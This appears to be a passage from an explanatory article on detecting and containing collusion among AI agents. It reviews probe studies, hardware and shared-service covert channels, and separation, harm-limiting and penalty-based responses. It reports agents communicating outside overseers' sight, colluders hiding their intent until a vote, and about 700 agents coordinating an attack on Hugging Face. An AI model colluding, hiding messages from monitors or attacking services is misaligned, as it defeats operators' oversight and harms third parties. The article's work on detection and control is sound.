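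Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found a reason to discount the near-perfect scores. In the earlier tests, every colluder had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused it. The published type of probe couldn't tell these agents from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained with refusers separated the two groups perfectly, but its score fell to 0.61 when the text no longer contained the instruction.

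In the same study, the timing of a test could inflate its results. A simple rule that looked for votes for the colluders' option scored 0.990 after a committee had voted, but detected nothing before the vote. Reading the discussion helped little, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for that option before the vote.

The decision to collude leaves some trace. When agents with identical instructions were free to choose whether to collude, a probe trained on their choices scored 0.73 with the instruction removed. At a 1% false alarm rate, it detected 45% of attempts. When Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal into a model's weights instead of stating it in the instructions, probes identified the colluding agents with a score of 0.995.

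A detector that recognizes instructions is still useful to an operator who fears that an outsider has planted instructions. It would be less useful in a case like July's, where nobody told the agents to communicate. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes a method that needs no labelled examples of collusion. It looks for concepts that two agents share more strongly with each other than with the rest of the group.

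Probes examine a model's internal activity, whatever medium the agents use to communicate, so in principle they could reveal collusion over a shared cache as well as in table talk. None of these experiments included a hardware channel, though. Developers have the access needed to probe their own models, but customers of a closed model do not.

### Three responses and their costs

The most direct response is to remove sharing wherever possible and put a guaranteed limit on the rest. This works regardless of what the agents want or how good their codes are. Its main drawback is idle hardware, such as the 125 machines that time protection would require for the 1,000 agents of the Fermat run. But separation can't stop copies of one model from making the same choice. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) adds that operators can't contain what they can't see.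 An operator who spent the whole budget on separation would have little means of noticing if the separation failed.

Schroeder de Witt would rather limit the harm that agents can do together, since nobody can guarantee that they won't communicate. In the Fermat run, for example, a computer can check the finished proof, so even 1,000 colluding agents could not get a false one accepted if the checker and the theorem statement were sound. Most work has no such check. For a code review or a financial report, the operator needs approval from people, which is slow, or from another model, which may make the same mistakes. Restricting what agents can do also reduces the useful work they can do.

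Idowu and colleagues suggest adapting methods from competition law, such as penalties for collusion and rewards for the first agent to report it. In one simulation they cite, a penalty for charging more than the market average nearly eliminated collusion between pricing programs. But an operator has to know which agent to penalize, which is hard when coordination emerges from a whole group. A developer can also replace a penalized agent with a slightly altered copy, and harsh penalties may discourage useful cooperation.

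Other operators may reasonably treat hardware channels as a minor problem because agents have easier ways to communicate. The malware that ESET reviewed crossed air gaps on USB drives, and OpenAI's agents used a shared software service in July. According to Oxford Engineering, about 700 of those agents then coordinated an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Checking shared services and files first also costs much less than buying separate servers.

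Closing the easier routes first may cause problems later. As operators close them, agents have more reason to communicate through shared hardware, which OpenAI's October tests showed they can already do. Wiring, power supplies and server layouts are hard to change once a data centre is running. Operators still have good reason to start with the easier routes, but that doesn't justify telling a customer or a regulator that the log contains every message.
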